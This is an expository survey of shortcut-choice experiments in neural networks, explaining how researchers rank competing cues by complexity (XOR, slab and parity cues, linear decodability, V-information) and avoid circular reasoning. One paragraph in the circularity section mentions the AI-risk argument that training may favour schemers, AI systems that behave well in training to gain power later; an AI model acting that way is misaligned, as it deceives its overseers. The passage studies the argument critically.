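# Measuring the relative complexity of competing cues in shortcut-choice experiments

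## Why experiments rank cues before testing which one a network adopts

In a shortcut-choice experiment, researchers train a neural network on data in which two or more properties of the input predict the correct label, then test which ones the network uses. Usually it relies on one and neglects the rest. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, with some on language models. Much of it grew out of the practical problem that networks that score well on familiar test data fail when the data change, because they relied on a property that merely happened to correlate with the label.

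A training set might contain only red triangles, labelled 1, and blue squares, labelled 2. A network can get a perfect training score by using either colour or shape, so the score doesn't show which it used. A blue triangle distinguishes the two, because a network that uses shape will label it 1 and a network that uses colour will label it 2. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same test for three properties with a small blue triangle, for which the answers 1, 2 and 3 indicate size, shape and colour respectively.

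The training data do not determine which rule is right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a small network learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. The experimenters meant it to learn shape, but nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended answer, and new test images showed that the network had used the object's position instead. Words like "choose" and "prefer", which are common in this literature, mean that training produced weights whose output follows one property of the input and ignores another.

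### The terms and the design

A cue is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, that predicts the label in training. Many papers call it a feature. Scimeca and colleagues formally define a cue as a way of labelling, so the colour cue is the assignment of labels that results from sorting every image by colour. Under this definition, the complexity of the colour cue is how hard it is to learn to sort by colour, which researchers can measure without any competing cue in the data.

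Predictivity is how often a cue agrees with the label in the training data. In the red-triangle example, both cues have a predictivity of 100%. Most of the experiments hold predictivity equal because, if colour agreed with the label in 99% of images and shape in 80%, a network that used colour would be fitting the data better, and simplicity wouldn't be needed to explain its choice. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates predictivity from availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use a cue.

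The core cue is the one the experimenter intends the network to use, and the shortcut cue is an easier alternative. Hermann and colleagues reserve "shortcut" for a cue that is more available and less predictive than the core cue, whereas in many other experiments the two predict the label equally well. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, call a cue core if two inputs share its value exactly when they share a label. On the red triangles and blue squares alone, colour and shape would both meet this definition. Shape becomes the only core cue only after someone decides that a blue triangle should have the same label as a red one.

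"Shortcut" is also a comparative word. Li and colleagues write that defining one "requires a comparison between features", and they define a cue as a shortcut relative to another cue. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pairs of equally predictive cues. The networks relied more on colour than on shape, but more on shape than on texture. Whether shape is a shortcut therefore depends on the competing cue, so an experiment needs to rank the cues.

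Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simpler functions among those that fit the data. Some researchers attribute it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step on small batches of data. Others think it arises before training, because most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, as *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats "shortcut bias" and "simplicity bias" as names for the same property, that networks learn simpler cues first. This shorthand is convenient, but it is a risky starting point for research because it assumes that the shortcut is the simpler cue, which experiments need to show.

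The experiments have three steps. Researchers first rank the cues by some measure of simplicity, assessing each one separately. They then train a network on data in which the cues vary together, so that each alone gives a perfect score (a diagonal training set). Finally, they test the network on inputs where the cues point to different labels (a conflict test).

The usual way to score the conflict test, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, is to label the test images once by each cue and compute the network's accuracy under each set of labels. If the test set pairs every colour with every shape equally often, a network that uses only colour scores 100% under the colour labels and 50%, which is chance for two classes, under the shape labels. Scores in between suggest that the network uses a mixture of cues or something the experimenters did not label. Scimeca and colleagues suspected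 an unlabelled cue in their experiment with photographs of faces, because ethnicity, gender and age together did not account for the network's success on ordinary test images.

Conflict tests can also mislead when their images do not show both cues legibly. The best-known test uses images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, made by repainting a photograph in the style of a second picture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this problem in many of these images. In one, a keyboard repainted with elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. When they asked people to name the cues, agreement between raters (on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

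The usual score is the number of shape answers as a share of all answers that match either cue, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A strong "preference" may therefore reflect how the test images were made. Coloured shapes mostly avoid this problem because the blue triangle comes from the same drawing program as the training images, and only the combination is new.

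### The danger of circularity

Suppose a researcher trains a network to label red triangles 1 and blue squares 2 without first ranking colour and shape by complexity. She shows it a blue triangle, it answers 2, and she concludes that it used colour because colour is simpler. If her only evidence that colour is simpler is that the network used it, an answer of 1 would have made shape the simpler cue. Either result would fit the claim that networks prefer simple cues, so her experiment cannot test it.

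Researchers can fall into circular reasoning by calling a cue simple because the network adopted it, then using its simplicity to explain the adoption. This is easy to do when simplicity is vaguely defined, because one can always find some sense in which the winning cue was the simple one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) complained in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that writers were using simplicity bias to explain why networks generalise well while "the precise notion of simplicity remains vague". Some measures of the bias carry the same risk. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists, among earlier measures, the gap between a network's accuracy on spurious cues and its accuracy on reliable ones. That gap is the outcome of a conflict test, so it measures a bias towards simplicity only if someone has already shown by other means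 that the spurious cue is simpler.

Li and colleagues define a shortcut by the errors a network makes. To compare colour with shape, they measure how far the network wrongly gives different labels to images that share a shape but differ in colour, and then to images that share a colour but differ in shape. The cue that produces more wrong separations is the shortcut relative to the other. One of their theorems shows that a shortcut exists whenever a core cue exists and the network gets some inputs right and some wrong. This definition describes errors well, but it could not support the claim that networks err because shortcuts are simple, since ease of learning does not appear in the formula. Li and colleagues do not rest that claim on it. They tie early learning to how much of the variation in the inputs a cue accounts for, which can be computed without looking at the network's errors.

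Availability also risks a circular definition. Hermann and colleagues introduce it as whatever makes a network likelier to use a cue than statistics alone would predict. On its own, that would make "networks use the more available cue" true by definition. But they also name two properties of the data that they expect to raise availability, vary each while holding predictivity fixed, and check whether the network's reliance shifts. This tests the claim without using the network's choice to decide which cue is more available.

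A milder form of circularity appears in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019). Networks in that study favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one, and the suggested reason was learning time. The high-level cue, a set of symbols, took by far the most passes through the training data to learn, while the others took fewer than 100. The explanation is not entirely circular, because learning time is a different observation from the choice of cue. But it was measured on the same kind of network under the same training procedure, and finding that networks use the cues they learn fastest can only tell us about learning speed. It doesn't establish whether those cues are simpler in any other sense.

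Some writers on AI risk argue that training favours systems whose goals are simplest to specify, and so may favour schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. This argument is empty unless we can tell which of two goals is simpler before seeing which one training produced. Researchers have tried to build and check measures that allow this kind of advance comparison in shortcut-choice experiments.

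### What an independent ranking must do

To avoid circularity, a ranking of cues by complexity has to come from measurements that leave out the choice data. Hermann and Lampinen take theirs from untrained networks, before any choice exists. Scimeca and colleagues take theirs from separate training runs, one cue at a time. They present the ranking after the choices it explains, which does not make the measurement circular. But a researcher who already has the choice data could try five measures of simplicity and report the one that matches, and the ranking would then depend on the choices. Fixing the measure in advance prevents this.

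The ranking also has to predict which cue the network adopts, and a correct prediction is stronger evidence when there are more cues. With two cues, a random guess gets the order right half the time. With four, there are 24 possible orders, so a random guess is right one time in 24. Agreement across different network designs and random starting weights also makes it less likely that the match is a quirk of one setup.

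The prediction that a network will adopt the simpler cue must be able to fail, and it sometimes does. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which each input carried two signals about its class. One was a shift along a single direction, which lets a straight boundary separate the classes. The other was distance from the centre of a plane, with one class on an inner ring and the other on an outer ring, which requires a curved boundary. The shift is usually considered simpler, so the network would be expected to learn it. But when the shift lay along a direction that the network's architecture made hard to learn from, the network learned the rings. The shift may not have been simple for that network, but defending simplicity bias this way is circular without a new measure of simplicity that can be computed beforehand.

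The prediction that a network will prefer the simpler cue can also fail at some stages of training. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) tests for simplicity bias with a complexity score computed separately from each feature's contribution to the output. Among 10,000 features extracted at the end of training, the important ones tended to be simple. After the first pass through the data, however, important features were spread about evenly over the range of complexity. Because complexity and contribution were measured separately, the analysis could find the bias at one stage of training and not at another.

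### Kolmogorov complexity and why it needs a stand-in

Most of these researchers implicitly think of simplicity as low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program, in some fixed programming language, that prints it. A text that repeats "01" for a million characters has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its own length, because no program can do much better than storing the whole record and printing it.

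The idea carries over from texts to rules. Scimeca and colleagues, following earlier work, define the complexity of a cue as

$$K(p_{Y|X}) = \min_{\mathcal{L}(f;X,Y)<\delta} K(f)$$

Here $p_{Y|X}$ is the labelling determined by the cue, $f$ is any function from images to labels, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the errors of $f$, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. The cue's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces its labels almost perfectly. This definition doesn't depend on which cue a network chooses, so it can rank cues independently of that choice.

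No general procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary object. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and for some of those there is no way to tell whether they will eventually stop and give the right output or run forever. A search therefore gives only an upper limit on the complexity, which is the length of the shortest program found so far. Even if the shortest program found for colour is shorter than the shortest found for shape, shape could still be the simpler cue, because a shorter program for it may not have been found yet.

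Dependence on the programming language is a second difficulty, and for simple cues it may be the worse one. Write $K_A$ and $K_B$ for complexity measured in languages A and B. For every object $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the two languages and not on $x$. It reflects the cost of writing an interpreter for one language in the other. For very long objects a fixed constant hardly matters. But if the gap between two cues in language A is $g$, the same order is guaranteed in language B only when $g$ exceeds $2c$, and an interpreter is a long program next to a rule for telling red from blue. In a language with a built-in command for counting corners, the triangle rule could well come out shorter than the colour rule.

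So every experiment uses a computable stand-in for complexity. Lempel-Ziv complexity works for very small problems. It is based on a compression method that reads through a string and builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns it finds, and a string with more patterns counts as more complex. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) both use it as their main measure. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 possible input combinations, so its answers can be written in order as a 128-bit string and compressed. The method doesn't work for images, because even an image of 8 by 8 black or white pixels has $2^{64}$ possible versions, far too many to list.

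For images and text, practical measures of a cue's complexity rely on a model that learns or reads the cue. Researchers count the parameters of the smallest network that masters the cue, test how well a simple classifier recovers it from a network's internal activity, or add up the bits needed to transmit the labels with a learner's help. Each measure depends on the learner, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that their description length depends on the learning algorithm, which may have prior knowledge of the task built in. A cue that is simple for one learner can be complex for another, so any claim that one cue is simpler is relative to a learner. Shah and colleagues avoid choosing a learner by designing cues whose order of difficulty is known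 before any network sees the data.

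## Cues whose difficulty is set by construction

The simplest way to build the order of difficulty into the data is to pair a cue that a single weighted sum can detect with one that no weighted sum can detect.

### Linear separability, XOR and parity

A cue is linearly separable, or linear, if a classifier can read it by multiplying each input number by a fixed weight, adding the results and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold. For two input bits, OR is 1 if at least one bit is 1, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if exactly one bit is 1.

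| First bit | Second bit | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5 compute OR. No weights compute XOR. Suppose that weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a threshold $t$ did. The top row requires $0 \le t$, and the two middle rows require $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$, so

$$w_1 + w_2 > 2t \ge t$$

But the bottom row requires $w_1 + w_2 \le t$, which is a contradiction. A network with an intermediate layer can compute XOR, for example by using one unit that computes OR, another that detects two 1s, and an output that subtracts the second from the first. XOR therefore needs a larger network than OR, regardless of training.

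Parity extends XOR to more bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help predict the parity, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner therefore does no better after finding only some of the relevant bits, which makes parity hard for methods that improve a network in small steps.

### A linear cue against an XOR cue

Hermann and Lampinen define a cue's difficulty as the minimum complexity of a network that can extract it. By this definition, an XOR cue is provably harder than a linear one. They trained networks on 32-bit strings with a linear cue in the first 16 bits and an XOR cue in the other 16. The XOR cue was the parity of two of its 16 bits, and the remaining 14 were random. They fixed the XOR cue's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the linear cue's from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

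A five-layer network was trained on 256 examples, and its reliance on each cue was measured on test inputs in which the other cue no longer predicted the label. The network used the XOR cue when the linear cue was weak and shifted to the linear cue as that cue became more predictive. At a predictivity of 0.8, it already relied more on the linear cue, although the XOR cue was still right more often.

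Preferring the linear cue lowers accuracy. A classifier that follows the XOR cue gets 90% of new inputs right, while one that follows the linear cue gets 80%. The two halves of the input were generated separately, so when the cues disagree the XOR answer is the better guess, with odds of 9 to 1 against 4 to 1 for the linear answer. No combination of the two cues therefore does better than XOR alone. The difference in accuracy can't explain why the classifier chooses the linear cue, but a difficulty ranking fixed in advance can.

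The size of the training set probably matters here. The network had about 53,000 weights for 256 examples, so it could fit the linear cue and memorise the exceptions, which would leave little pressure to learn XOR.

Hermann and Lampinen also followed the network during training when the linear cue had a predictivity of only 0.65. Before training, a linear classifier could recover the linear cue from the network's last hidden layer about 75% of the time, but could not recover the XOR cue at all. The network learned the linear cue early, and its reliance on that cue then fell, though not to chance, as it learned the more predictive XOR cue.

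In runs where the network relied on the linear cue, the XOR cue became hard to recover from the hidden layer. A small non-linear decoder trained on 2,048 examples did little better than a linear one. Single input bits could still be decoded with around 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the information about the bits without combining them into XOR.

### Counting the straight pieces of a boundary

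A linear cue and an XOR cue give only two grades of difficulty. Shah and colleagues built a finer scale. Each of their cues is a single number, and its difficulty is the smallest number of straight pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that cue alone.

If negative numbers belong to one class and positive numbers to the other, the classifier's score needs only one straight piece. If one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, the classifier needs a V-shaped score, which has two pieces. Shah and colleagues call this a 3-slab cue because the classes alternate over three intervals. In general, a cue with $k$ slabs needs $k-1$ pieces, so a 5-slab cue needs four and a 7-slab cue needs six.

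Each input in their main datasets had 50 numbers, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One dataset combined a linear cue with 49 5-slab cues. Another combined a 5-slab cue with 49 7-slab cues to test whether the effect depends on having a linear cue. The researchers also randomly rotated the data so that no cue corresponded to a single input position.

The experiment tested which cues a trained network used by giving one group of cues random values in the test inputs, which broke their link with the label, and leaving the rest unchanged. Performance was scored on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the simplest cue reduced the score to about 0.5, while randomising all 49 harder cues left it at 1.00. The same pattern held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, in the dataset where the simplest cue was itself a 5-slab, and when one linear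 cue competed with 249 harder ones. The networks could learn the harder cues, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the simplest cue was removed.

Shah and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the problem with one linear cue and one 3-slab cue, a network with one hidden layer ends up relying almost entirely on the linear cue. This holds even when the linear cue separates the classes by a much narrower gap than the 3-slab cue does.

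Networks could rely on the simplest cue even when other cues were more accurate. In one dataset, the linear cue predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and the 49 competing 7-slab cues were always right. Shah and colleagues trained six networks on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each and keeping the best. All six scored about 95% on new data and fell to chance when they randomised the linear cue.

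The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, which is higher than the linear cue alone can give. They had memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning any of the 49 cues that would have explained them. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, its training error is close to zero, which leaves little error to drive further change.

An appendix to the same study shows that the number of pieces predicts which cue a network adopts only under an assumption about its starting weights. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7-slab cues alone, then continued training it on data that also contained a linear cue, and it used both kinds. When they instead started from a mixture of the pretrained weights and random ones, with at least half of the mixture random, the network used only the linear cue, although the number of pieces was the same. Most experiments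 of this kind start from random weights.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues also made a dataset that looks more like real images. Each picture stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck.

Four standard image networks all relied on the digit. Replacing the photographs at random left their score at 1.00, and replacing the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.52. Two other choices of digits and photographs gave the same result. The photographs were informative, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% when it classified them without digits.

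The ranking is less certain in this dataset than in the slab data because nobody counted the linear pieces a decision boundary needs to tell a car from a truck. The digits stand in for the linear cue and the photographs for the slabs only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, but it rests on the common experience that networks learn digits more easily, which is close to the kind of evidence that construction was meant to replace. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers settled for such data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and the features in half-artificial images are at least easy to identify.

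A doctoral thesis has since returned to these images. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer network on them in repeated rounds. After each round he applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of weights into ranked parts, each responding to one direction in the input. He took the three strongest directions from every layer except the last, reset the weights and trained again, this time blocking all the directions collected so far. In symbols, he replaced each update $\nabla W$ with

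$$\nabla W (I - \tilde{V}\tilde{V}^\top)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the columns of $\tilde{V}$ are the blocked directions.

In the first round the network behaved as Shah and colleagues would predict. When Yunis exchanged the digits and kept the labels, the error rose to nearly 100%, and exchanging the photographs changed nothing. In later rounds exchanging the photographs produced errors above 60%, and exchanging the digits produced a lower error than random guessing would. The network had begun to use the photographs, although its ordinary error on new images also rose.

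In the first round, the two strongest directions in the original network's first layer detected digits and carried little signal from the photographs. The network began using the photographs only after Yunis had blocked those directions.

Yunis also checked whether networks from early rounds held information about the photographs that did not show up in their answers. A linear classifier applied to the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. The second figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, so the difference is weak evidence. He adds that both figures are probably too high, because the classifier was nearly as large as the network.

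The neglect of the photographs that Shah and colleagues found is a result of ordinary training, and the same network can learn the photographs from the same images when it is prevented from using easier cues. The thesis also shows that the images contained more than two cues. After losing the coarse digit shapes, the network moved to finer and finer strokes within the digits, and it turned to the photographs only when little usable signal remained in the digits. An experimenter who ranks "digit" against "photograph" is therefore ranking two bundles of cues, and an unplanned cue may fall between them.

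The thesis proposes defining simplicity bias as the pull towards low-rank weights, which rely on a few strong directions. Using this definition to rank cues would be circular if one network were trained on both, because its strongest directions belong to whichever cue it adopted. A fair comparison would train a separate network on each cue and compare how many directions each cue needs. The blocking method also brought little improvement in a larger image network, ResNet-18. A set of networks trained with blocking reached 30.4% on images of a kind they had not trained on, against 29.8% for a set trained separately with different random starts.

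### Parity cues of different lengths

Parity lets the designer make a cue harder by adding bits. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parity cues to compare a plain multilayer perceptron with a small transformer. Each cue is a string of $d$ bits whose label is the parity of half of them, and the network has to work out which half. To lower a cue's predictivity, Paren makes the cue wrong in a fixed share of examples.

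Paren first trained networks on one cue at a time, which checks the scale without competition between cues. Longer cues were harder for both kinds of network, but the length at which learning failed depended on the network and how he trained it. With 8,000 examples the perceptron reliably learned cues of up to 16 bits, and with 80,000 it learned cues of up to 22 bits. The transformer also learned 16-bit cues from 8,000 examples repeated many times, but when every training step used new examples, it failed to learn 12-bit cues within the same 10,000 steps.

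He then put two cues in the same input. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85. The other had 6, 8, 10 or 12 bits and a predictivity from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Paren arranged the data so that the less predictive cue was never right when the more predictive one was wrong. Combining the two cues gained nothing, so a network could reach the best score only by using the more predictive one.

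With at least 80,000 training examples, both networks learned the more predictive cue in all cases, even when it was the longer one. For example, they learned a 12-bit cue that was always right over an easier 8-bit cue that was right 85% of the time. The transformer trained for more steps when it had more data, while the perceptron always trained for 10,000 steps.

This conflicts with the results for linear cues, where networks relied on a simpler but less reliable cue rather than XOR or 7-slab cues. Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Hermann and Lampinen used 256 examples, which a network can memorise, while Paren's result appears only with 80,000 or more. But the number of examples can't be the whole explanation, since Shah and colleagues found that networks relied on the linear cue with 40,000. The type of the easier cue may matter more. A linear cue can be partly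 decoded from an untrained network, while an 8-bit parity is no easier to decode at the start than a 12-bit one. If this early advantage is the main cause, networks should prefer the easier cue less strongly when both cues are parities than when one is linear and the other is a parity. Nobody has yet run that comparison with everything else held fixed.

Paren inferred which cue a network used from its test accuracy and did not run a conflict test. The two competing cues were also never equally predictive when their lengths differed, so the experiment shows how networks trade difficulty against predictivity but can't show which cue they adopt when predictivity is equal. That is the usual question in shortcut-choice research.

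Adding more cues made the networks rely on shortcuts again. In one dataset, Paren set five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, against one cue that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the data almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable cue once it had 10 bits or more. The easiest weak cues interfered least. When they had only 2 bits each, the networks failed to learn the reliable cue only once it had 14 bits or more. If simpler shortcuts always interfered more, these cues would have interfered most.

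Another dataset had five cues, and the longer ones were more predictive, from 4 bits at 60% to 12 bits at 100%. No network came close to the perfect score it would have achieved by using the 12-bit cue.

### Which notion of difficulty the designer has chosen

When cues are constructed, their order of complexity follows from the measure the designer chooses. XOR needs an extra layer, a 7-slab cue needs more pieces than a 5-slab cue, and a 12-bit parity has more candidate rules than an 8-bit one. These facts don't depend on which cue a network later chooses, so the method avoids circularity.

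But measures of complexity can disagree. One short line of code can compute the parity of any number of input bits, so the function is simple by Kolmogorov complexity. Yet a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir, which Paren cites, shows that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn fixed parities, and the guarantee of failure strengthens exponentially as the number of bits grows.

Even on Paren's own scale, the gap is small when measured in description length. Identifying the relevant half of a 4-bit string means choosing among 6 possibilities, which takes about 2.6 bits. For a 12-bit string there are 924 possibilities, so it takes about 9.9 bits. The cue that is easy to learn and the one that is often too hard to learn therefore differ by only about 7 bits.

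Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use another notion of complexity, Boolean sensitivity, which reflects how often flipping a single input bit changes the answer. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any relevant bit always reverses the answer. The researchers trained transformers on inputs with noisy bits and tested whether the models had learned the function that is correct without the noise. The transformers succeeded on several sparse parities, where an older type of recurrent network failed, but they usually failed on random functions of a few bits. The researchers attribute these failures to two things together: transformers are biased towards simple functions, and when the true function is random, the one that best fits noisy data is typically less sensitive.

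Paren suggests that the competing measures all reflect the information needed to describe a function, and so will usually agree outside carefully constructed cases. That may be right, but we can check the cues' order of complexity exactly only in constructed cases, and there the measures disagree.

The ranking also depends on how the designer encodes the input. If Hermann and Lampinen had added a 33rd bit equal to the XOR of the two relevant bits, the hard cue would have become linear, with the same meaning and predictivity. A construction ranks cues only within its own family, so it can't establish whether a 5-slab cue is harder than a 3-bit parity, or how many points of predictivity would offset one extra slab.

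Colour and shape in an ordinary photograph have no count of bits or slabs, and Paren notes that the count of linear pieces is hard to apply beyond toy data. To rank such cues, researchers have to go back to measuring a network.

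## Colour, shape and texture ranked by linear decodability

One way to rank colour, shape and texture is to measure how well a linear classifier can decode each from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for an input. Hermann and Lampinen did this in untrained networks. They then trained networks on pairs of cues that predicted the label equally well and checked which cue became easier to decode.

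### How linear decoding works

The researcher first freezes a network, so that its weights no longer change. She shows it a set of images and records the activations at one layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers $h$. She then fits a separate classifier for each cue. The colour classifier gets the lists with colour labels, and the shape classifier gets the same lists with shape labels. Each classifier computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities:

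$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

Fitting changes only the weights $w_k$ and the constants $b_k$. Finally, she tests each classifier on new images and compares its accuracy with chance, which is 14.3% for seven colours.

The classifier is linear so that it succeeds only if a weighted sum of the layer's activations already separates the classes. A large decoder could work out an object's shape from the raw pixels, so we would learn little about the network from its success.

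If every triangle in the images used to fit a "shape" decoder were red, the decoder could succeed by reading colour. Hermann and Lampinen therefore fitted their decoders on images in which the cues varied independently, even when they had trained the network itself on correlated cues. For each decoder they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and kept the best accuracy on validation images, which probably makes all the scores slightly optimistic.

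### Information in an untrained network

Information about an input can be decoded from a network with random weights because those weights still define a fixed function of the input. A random filter in the first layer multiplies the red, green and blue values of each pixel by arbitrary numbers and adds up the results, so a red square and a blue square almost always produce different totals. Across many such filters, red objects produce one pattern of activations and blue objects another, so a linear classifier can tell them apart. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which untrained networks proved useful for classifying images and removing noise from them.

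Colour is easier to decode than shape after this random processing, probably because an object's colour stays the same when the object moves or turns, while the pixels along its outline change. The study did not test this explanation.

### The Trifeature and Navon experiments

Hermann and Lampinen made a dataset called Trifeature, in which each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They put the shape at a random position, rotated it by up to 45 degrees either way, and rotated the texture separately. They made 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images. Their second dataset used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form the outline of a large letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

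The experiments used two standard image networks, the eight-layer AlexNet and the 50-layer ResNet-50, which has connections that skip over some layers. In both untrained networks, colour was the easiest Trifeature cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last layer that applies small filters across the image). On the Navon figures, decoders recovered both letters from that AlexNet layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance.

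Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify a single cue while the others varied independently of the label. The trained cue became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other cues became harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance.

The cue-competition experiments used 4,900 training images in which each shape always had the same colour, or each shape always had the same texture. The remaining cue was irrelevant to the label. After training on the colour and shape pair, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape considerably less so. After training on the shape and texture pair, shape was considerably more decodable than texture. The order was the same in both networks and matched the order before training.

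A random ranking of three cues would agree with both results one time in six. Hermann and Lampinen did not train on a colour and texture pair, so the claim that colour would beat texture depends on the order carrying over to that pair.

The losing cue sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, training on colour and shape reduced the decodability of shape below its untrained level in two layers, and training on shape and texture did the same to texture in the last convolutional layer. When one cue predicted the label perfectly and another matched it only some of the time, the decodability of the weaker cue generally stayed level or fell. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the match reached 90%, when the weaker cue became slightly easier to decode.

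In another analysis, Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently a network responded to each pair of images, then compared networks by correlating these measurements. Networks trained on one cue resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different cue. Training therefore seems to keep much of a network's initial organisation, which may be why the starting point matters.

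### Problems with the inference

Colour scored 100% in the untrained networks, so the ranking gives the order of the cues but not how far apart they are in difficulty. A set of bright, distinct colours and a set of similar reds might both reach 100%, even if one were easier to decode. Minimum description length (MDL) probing can distinguish cues with the same accuracy by counting the bits needed to transmit their labels.

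Decodability also depends on the network and layer being decoded. For the same Navon images, decoders reached over 60% accuracy on AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only about 25% on ResNet-50 before its final pooling step, which averages activations across the image. In AlexNet, accuracy fell in the later, fully connected layers. Part of this drop may be due to layer size, since the last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers and Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the next two layers to 29 units each for Trifeature. They leave the effect of layer width an open question.

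A more serious problem is that the image experiments use decodability both to rank the cues and to judge which one the networks used. Hermann and Lampinen did not run a conflict test on these networks, so we can only infer from the decoder's results that the networks used colour. Colour was perfectly decodable at the start, so its high score after training could partly be because training left it unchanged. The inference is still reasonable, since the networks had to use something to fit the labels and shape had become harder to decode, but a conflict test would have settled the question. Hermann and Lampinen did measure reliance directly in their experiment with linear and XOR cues, where the network's behaviour and its decodability scores broadly agreed.

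### Scoring complexity across layers

Decoding from one layer tests whether a cue is present there. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* uses a score that also reflects how early in the network a cue becomes readable. The score is based on V-information, which measures how much an input helps a limited class of predictors.

Ordinary mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, ignores the effort of extracting it. Encrypting an image leaves its mutual information with the object's colour unchanged, although without the key nobody could read the colour. V-information restricts the predictor to a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$:

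$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z)$ is the smallest average error a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without seeing $x$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid x)$ is the smallest average error when the predictor sees $x$. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the true value. For the linear predictors in the study, V-information reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(z)R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $z$ that a linear predictor explains.

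The complexity score averages V-information over the $n$ layers and subtracts the average from 1:

$$K(z,x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}(f_\ell(x) \to z)$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. Suppose a network has four layers and $z$ has a variance of 1. A feature that a linear predictor reads perfectly from every layer has a complexity of 0. If it can read the feature only from the last layer, the complexity is 0.75.

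The researchers applied this score to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used an algorithm to find 10,000 directions in the activations of the layer before the output, and treated each direction as a feature. Groups of features that responded to sky, sea, lines and watermarks scored low, while groups that responded to ears, whiskers and insect legs scored high.

Complex features tended to appear later in training. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became decodable was close to 0.5, so complexity accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in timing. The earlier finding that important features tend to be simple by the end of training concerns how much the model uses each feature, which the researchers could calculate because the output is a weighted sum of the features. The complex features still mattered together, as accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers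 removed them step by step, starting with the most complex.

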